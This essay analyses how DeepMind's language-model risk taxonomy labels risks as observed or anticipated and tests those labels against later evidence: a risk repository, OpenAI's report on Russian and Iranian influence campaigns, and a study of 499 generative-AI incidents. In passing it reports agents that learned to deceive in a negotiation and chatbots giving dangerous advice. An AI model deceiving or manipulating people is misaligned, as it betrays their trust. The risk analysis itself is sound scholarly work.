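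Slattery and colleagues almost certainly used the 2022 conference version as their starting framework, although *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) credits the 2021 report. They quote one of the framework's headings as "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information", which is the 2022 wording, whereas the 2021 report has "private information". The sixth area of their repository, "Socioeconomic & environmental harm", also follows the 2022 name.

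The March 2026 edition of their paper covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Of these documents, 43 came from a systematic search and the rest from recommendations up to December 2025. The first six of the repository's seven areas follow DeepMind's order and mostly have similar names.

Slattery and colleagues placed 1,506 of the risks, or 87%, in their version of the taxonomy. They had revised the categories to fit the material, so this figure does not measure how complete DeepMind's list was. Most of what they left out was too vague to classify or did not meet their definition of a risk.

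The revisers added an entry for attacks on AI systems and another for people losing agency by handing over decisions. They also looked for subjects that few of the 74 documents covered, such as risks from several AI systems interacting (7%) and the welfare of AI systems (3%), neither of which has an entry in DeepMind's list. Exclusionary norms no longer have a separate entry. Weapons, dropped from the headings in 2022, are back in a category with cyberattacks and mass harm. The 2023 authors had also restored them, so removing the word looks like a mistake.

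## Observed and anticipated risks

The 2021 and 2022 versions of the taxonomy both label every risk as "observed" or "anticipated". They define these labels differently, and neither version applies its definitions consistently.

### What the labels mean

In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues called a risk "observed" if people had already seen it, and "anticipated" if "further work is needed to indicate real-world manifestations of this risk". Under each heading they used one of two stock sentences, however strong or weak the examples that followed. They described an observed risk as "a well-documented problem" that needs a mitigation strategy and tools for testing models. For an anticipated risk, they said researchers still had to establish how likely it was and when it would be a significant concern.

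In 2022, Weidinger and colleagues classified a language model risk as observed if it had "already been evidenced in LMs", and as anticipated if it had not but seemed likely enough to merit attention. They based the anticipated risks on assessments of other language technologies, and expected more of these risks to be observed over time.

The label also matters more in the 2022 paper, because only observed risks come with passages on evidence and mitigation. Illegitimate surveillance, for example, is an anticipated risk and gets one paragraph with no mitigation of its own. It is covered only by the general advice for malicious uses, which is to release models responsibly and monitor how people use them.

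The table counts the labels by risk heading, using the 2022 names for the areas.

| Risk area | 2021: observed / anticipated | 2022: observed / anticipated |
|---|---|---|
| I. Discrimination, Hate speech and Exclusion | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| II. Information Hazards | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| III. Misinformation Harms | 3 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| IV. Malicious Uses | 0 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| V. Human-Computer Interaction Harms | 1 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
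| VI. Environmental and Socioeconomic harms | 2 / 2 | 1 / 3 |
| Total | 11 / 10 | 10 / 10 |

The totals of observed and anticipated risks hardly changed, although several entries did. Merging two misinformation entries removed one observed risk. Dropping the separate entry on secrets removed one anticipated risk, and giving manipulation its own entry added one. Disinformation and unequal access to benefits swapped labels, which did not affect the totals.

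The warning about military secrets now falls under privacy leaks, which are classed as an observed risk. It appears in the passage headed "Evidence", although it is still a prediction.

### The two reversals

Weidinger and colleagues classified disinformation as an anticipated risk in 2021, along with the other three malicious uses, and as an observed risk in 2022. New evidence explains little of the change. The 2022 paper's passage on the evidence cites three works, all of which they had already cited in 2021. Its appendix adds one newer paper, on using language models for propaganda.

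The new definition is a better explanation. One of the three works is a news story about a college student who used GPT-3 to write a blog post that reached first place on Hacker News, a site where people in the technology industry share links. Few readers noticed that a machine had written it. The story meets the 2022 definition because it is evidence that a language model can write convincing false text. The 2021 definition came closer to requiring evidence that someone had run a disinformation campaign with a language model, which the story does not provide.

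The 2022 revision moved unequal access to benefits from observed to anticipated, which is the better label under the 2022 definition. In the 2021 entry, the authors called this risk well documented, but most of their argument was conditional: developers "may" find it easier to build products for groups whose language the model handles well, and poorer populations may then fall further behind. Their firmest finding is about technology in general, which they describe as the biggest single driver of rising income inequality worldwide.

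The appendix to the 2022 paper doesn't reflect the change. Weidinger and colleagues still list "unequally distributed benefit" among the risks with evidence from large-scale language models, citing Bender and colleagues. They also cite evidence for two other risks that the main text calls anticipated, cybersecurity and the exploitation of users' trust. A reader of the appendix alone would conclude that 13 of the 20 risks had evidence, not 10.

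### Output, use and harm

"Observed" can mean that a model produced a harmful output, that someone used a model harmfully, or that people were harmed. A researcher with access to a model can demonstrate a harmful output in an afternoon. Demonstrating harmful use requires finding the user, and demonstrating harm to people requires tracing it back to the model, which is usually much harder.

Most of the evidence in the 2022 paper concerns what models output, even under headings that name a harm. For the risk of material harm from false information, Weidinger and colleagues cite a GPT-3 chatbot that advised a fictitious patient to commit suicide, a warning that wrong information about traffic law could lead to an accident, and tests in which models failed to tell ethical from unethical actions. None of these hurt anyone, so they support the claim that models give dangerous advice, and the material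 harm is inferred from that.

The evidence for exclusionary norms is that GPT-3 tends to give common answers in place of rare correct ones. This evidence is less closely related to the risk it is listed under, because giving a wrong answer is a factual error and resembles the exclusion of a social group only by analogy.

The evidence for privacy leaks is stronger. Carlini and colleagues sampled text from GPT-2 and found phone numbers and email addresses that the model had memorised. Weidinger and colleagues cite that study's estimate that at least 0.1% of the samples were word-for-word copies of training text. The 2021 report also describes ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda, which disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. A class-action lawsuit followed. The 2022 paper's evidence passage omits this case, although it comes closer to showing harm than the GPT-2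 result does.

Weidinger and colleagues cite evidence of real environmental damage, but the emissions figures come from training LMs, while the heading refers to operating them. Training Gopher, for instance, produced a net 380 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which they compare to about 300 return flights between London and New York for one passenger. For operation, they had only claims from Amazon and Nvidia about shares of computing work.

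The evidence that disinformation causes harm is separate from the evidence that language models can produce it. In 2017 automated submissions swamped a US government consultation on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. This damaged a real public process, but Weidinger and colleagues attribute it to bots, not large language models. The evidence on language models comes mainly from demonstrations, such as tests in which people could not tell machine-written fake news from fake news written by humans. Together these make the risk credible, but they don't establish that anyone had used a language model to cause this kind of harm by 2022.

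The evidence on gendered assistants comes from products already in use. A study of five commercial voice assistants in South Korea found that all had female voices and described themselves as beautiful. But Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that most dialogue tools then did not rely on LMs, so under the 2022 definition this risk should arguably have been classed as anticipated. The study is evidence of how companies designed assistants, and it supports a reasonable worry that they would design the next ones the same way. Critics also argue that such designs encourage people to see women as tools, but this is not a measured effect.

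Weidinger and colleagues also sometimes apply a stricter threshold for calling a risk observed. They list manipulation as anticipated, although they write that "it has already been observed" that software agents could learn to deceive in a negotiation. This caution may be sensible, since the experiment involved two agents and no human victim, but applying it throughout would have moved several observed risks to the anticipated category.

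### Why "anticipated" does not mean minor

Neither definition mentions severity. Readers could easily think the distinction is about severity, though, because the 2021 stock sentence for observed risks calls for a mitigation strategy and the one for anticipated risks calls for further analysis. The shorter treatment in 2022 could leave the same impression.

Some invented numbers show why this would be a mistake. Suppose an observed risk is certain to harm 1,000 people, and an anticipated one has a 1% chance of harming a million. The expected number of people harmed is then

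1 · 1,000 = 1,000 for the observed risk, and 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 10,000 for the anticipated one.

The expected harm from the anticipated risk is ten times as great, even though it will probably never happen. The authors give no such estimates, so a reader can't rank the risks this way. But a company that dealt with all the observed risks before looking at any anticipated ones would be ranking them by how easy they were to document. If it had followed the 2021 version, it would have left every malicious use until last.

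A label can also go out of date, as with the risk of LMs writing code for cyberattacks. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues wrote that people still had to correct and select the code LMs produced, but expected models to need less of this help as they improved. The creators of the model behind Copilot, a coding assistant based on GPT-3, had suggested that such tools might make it cheaper to develop malware that changes its features to avoid detection. Because this was a forecast, it was fair to label the risk "anticipated" at the time.

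The same entry also included a demonstration in which Ranade and colleagues used GPT-2 to write false reports of cyber threats, and expert analysts believed them. This was at least as strong as the evidence used to classify disinformation as an observed risk a few months later, although the demonstration involved false text rather than working code.

Updating the label would require knowing whether attackers now use models to write code. Measuring the harm would also require knowing what those attackers could have done without the models. A rise in attacks would not be enough to show that models were responsible, because attackers may have become more numerous or found weaker targets in the same period.

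### Disinformation in 2026

There is now direct evidence that government operatives, or people working in governments' interests, use language models in influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two campaigns, one run from Russia and one from Iran, whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

The Russian group ran a supposed research organisation in Latin America called the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that its main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The group hired local people who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the centre published seems to have been these employees' own research rather than AI-generated text, but the operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked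 documents.

The operators also used ChatGPT for office work. Huo reports in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that they used it to write updates for their bosses. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), this was their main use, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them creating campaign material.

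This differs from the scenario anticipated in the taxonomy, in which a model would write hundreds of texts and a person would pick the best, making disinformation cheaper. The Iranian campaign looks more like that scenario. It used seven invented journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted AI-written comments on social media, but Antoniuk reports that these appeared to attract little attention.

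There is good evidence that both campaigns used ChatGPT, but weaker evidence that they did harm. Some of the Russian group's claims spread far enough to draw official denials, but nobody has measured how many readers believed them. The operators told their superiors that news outlets had picked up their stories, but they had reason to exaggerate. OpenAI can see only what people do with its own products, so its account can't show how much cheaper or more effective ChatGPT made either campaign.

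### A study of 499 incidents

A broader test would compare the taxonomy with a record of what has gone wrong. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University come closest to this in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, first released in May 2025. They analysed 499 publicly reported incidents from two databases whose entries people submit and review by hand. They included only incidents involving generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video.

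Two authors coded the incidents. They trained together on a random 10%, coded the rest separately, and discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. For each incident they recorded the type of output, up to two groups of people affected, up to two harms, and every failure that contributed. Where a report didn't say whether anyone had come to harm, they assumed that harm had occurred. For example, one chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they coded the case as though this had been the wrong decision.

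The study by Li and colleagues is only an indirect test of DeepMind's original list, because it used the 2023 revision rather than the 2021 or 2022 version and combined it with other taxonomies. Two of its 12 categories of harm, "misinformation" and "representation and toxicity", come from the 2023 list. Nine come from a taxonomy by Abercrombie and colleagues, and the privacy category comes from a third source.

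Their main results concern how the harms came about:

| Finding | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| A failure in how people used the system | 301 | 60% |
| Malicious use (included in the row above) | 198 | 40% |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | 17% |
| Hallucination, i.e. false output presented as fact | 56 | 11% |
| Systems producing text only | 219 | 44% |

Malicious use was the most common single failure. In 2021 DeepMind's original taxonomy classed all four malicious uses as anticipated, and its authors expected anticipated risks to become observed. The malicious incidents are weak evidence that this happened, because the taxonomy covered only text and most of the incidents seem to have involved deepfakes. Malicious use was the leading failure for every kind of output except text. One of the frauds that Li and colleagues cite, in which criminals imitated a chief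 executive's voice, was in the news in 2019, before work on the taxonomy began.

The text incidents are more relevant and include false legal cases that people submitted to courts after a chatbot invented them. A Canadian lawyer who did this in a divorce case said she hadn't known that ChatGPT could make things up, and received a reprimand. The 2022 evidence on material harm lacked this kind of consequence, so that risk now deserves its "observed" label in the stronger sense. Li and colleagues also found students using AI to cheat, which the taxonomy had listed under fraud as an anticipated risk.

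Some harms took a form that the taxonomy had not described. It included the risk that models would imitate artists well enough to replace their work. Several magazines instead received so many poor AI-written stories that they stopped accepting submissions through their websites. Li and colleagues added this to their list of 41 harms as "overburdening ecosystems", because they had not found it in the earlier literature.

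These shares do not measure how common each harm is. Li and colleagues warn that sensational cases such as deepfakes may be overreported, while companies have little reason to publicise faults they find in their own products, and employees may hide their use of AI. The 56 hallucination incidents cannot be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many chatbot conversations they came from. Incidents were also coded by assuming the worst case, so a coded harm is not always confirmed.

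The databases also define an incident as a single event, so they are likely to miss harm that builds up slowly, which includes much of area VI. Environmental harm was too rare in the sample for the authors to include it in their comparison of causes, but this reflects what the databases record more than how much electricity is used.

### Customer-service jobs

An incident database would also miss job losses. Both versions of the taxonomy give customer service as an example of work that language models might automate, and both classify the effect on inequality and job quality as an anticipated risk.

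A fall in customer-service employment would not be enough to reclassify job loss from language models as an observed risk. In 2021 Weidinger and colleagues cited a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that this employment would decline by 2029 as companies automated more of the work. The projection predates the spread of chatbots built on large language models, so a decline on schedule would fit the older automation trend as well as the new technology. A better test would compare similar employers that adopted the models at different times, or check whether jobs disappeared faster than projected.

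Steady employment would not rule out the harm either. The bureau also expected demand for translators to grow rapidly despite better translation software, partly because demographic change would create more work. Automation can take over some tasks in an occupation while the number of jobs in it rises.

The authors thought widespread unemployment relatively unlikely in the short to medium term. They were more concerned that most new jobs would be low-paid, such as checking a model's output for mistakes, and that few would be well-paid jobs developing the technology. They also feared that customer-service staff would have to work faster, with less autonomy and less human contact. Testing these concerns would require data on wages and working conditions, because both could get worse while the number of jobs stayed the same.
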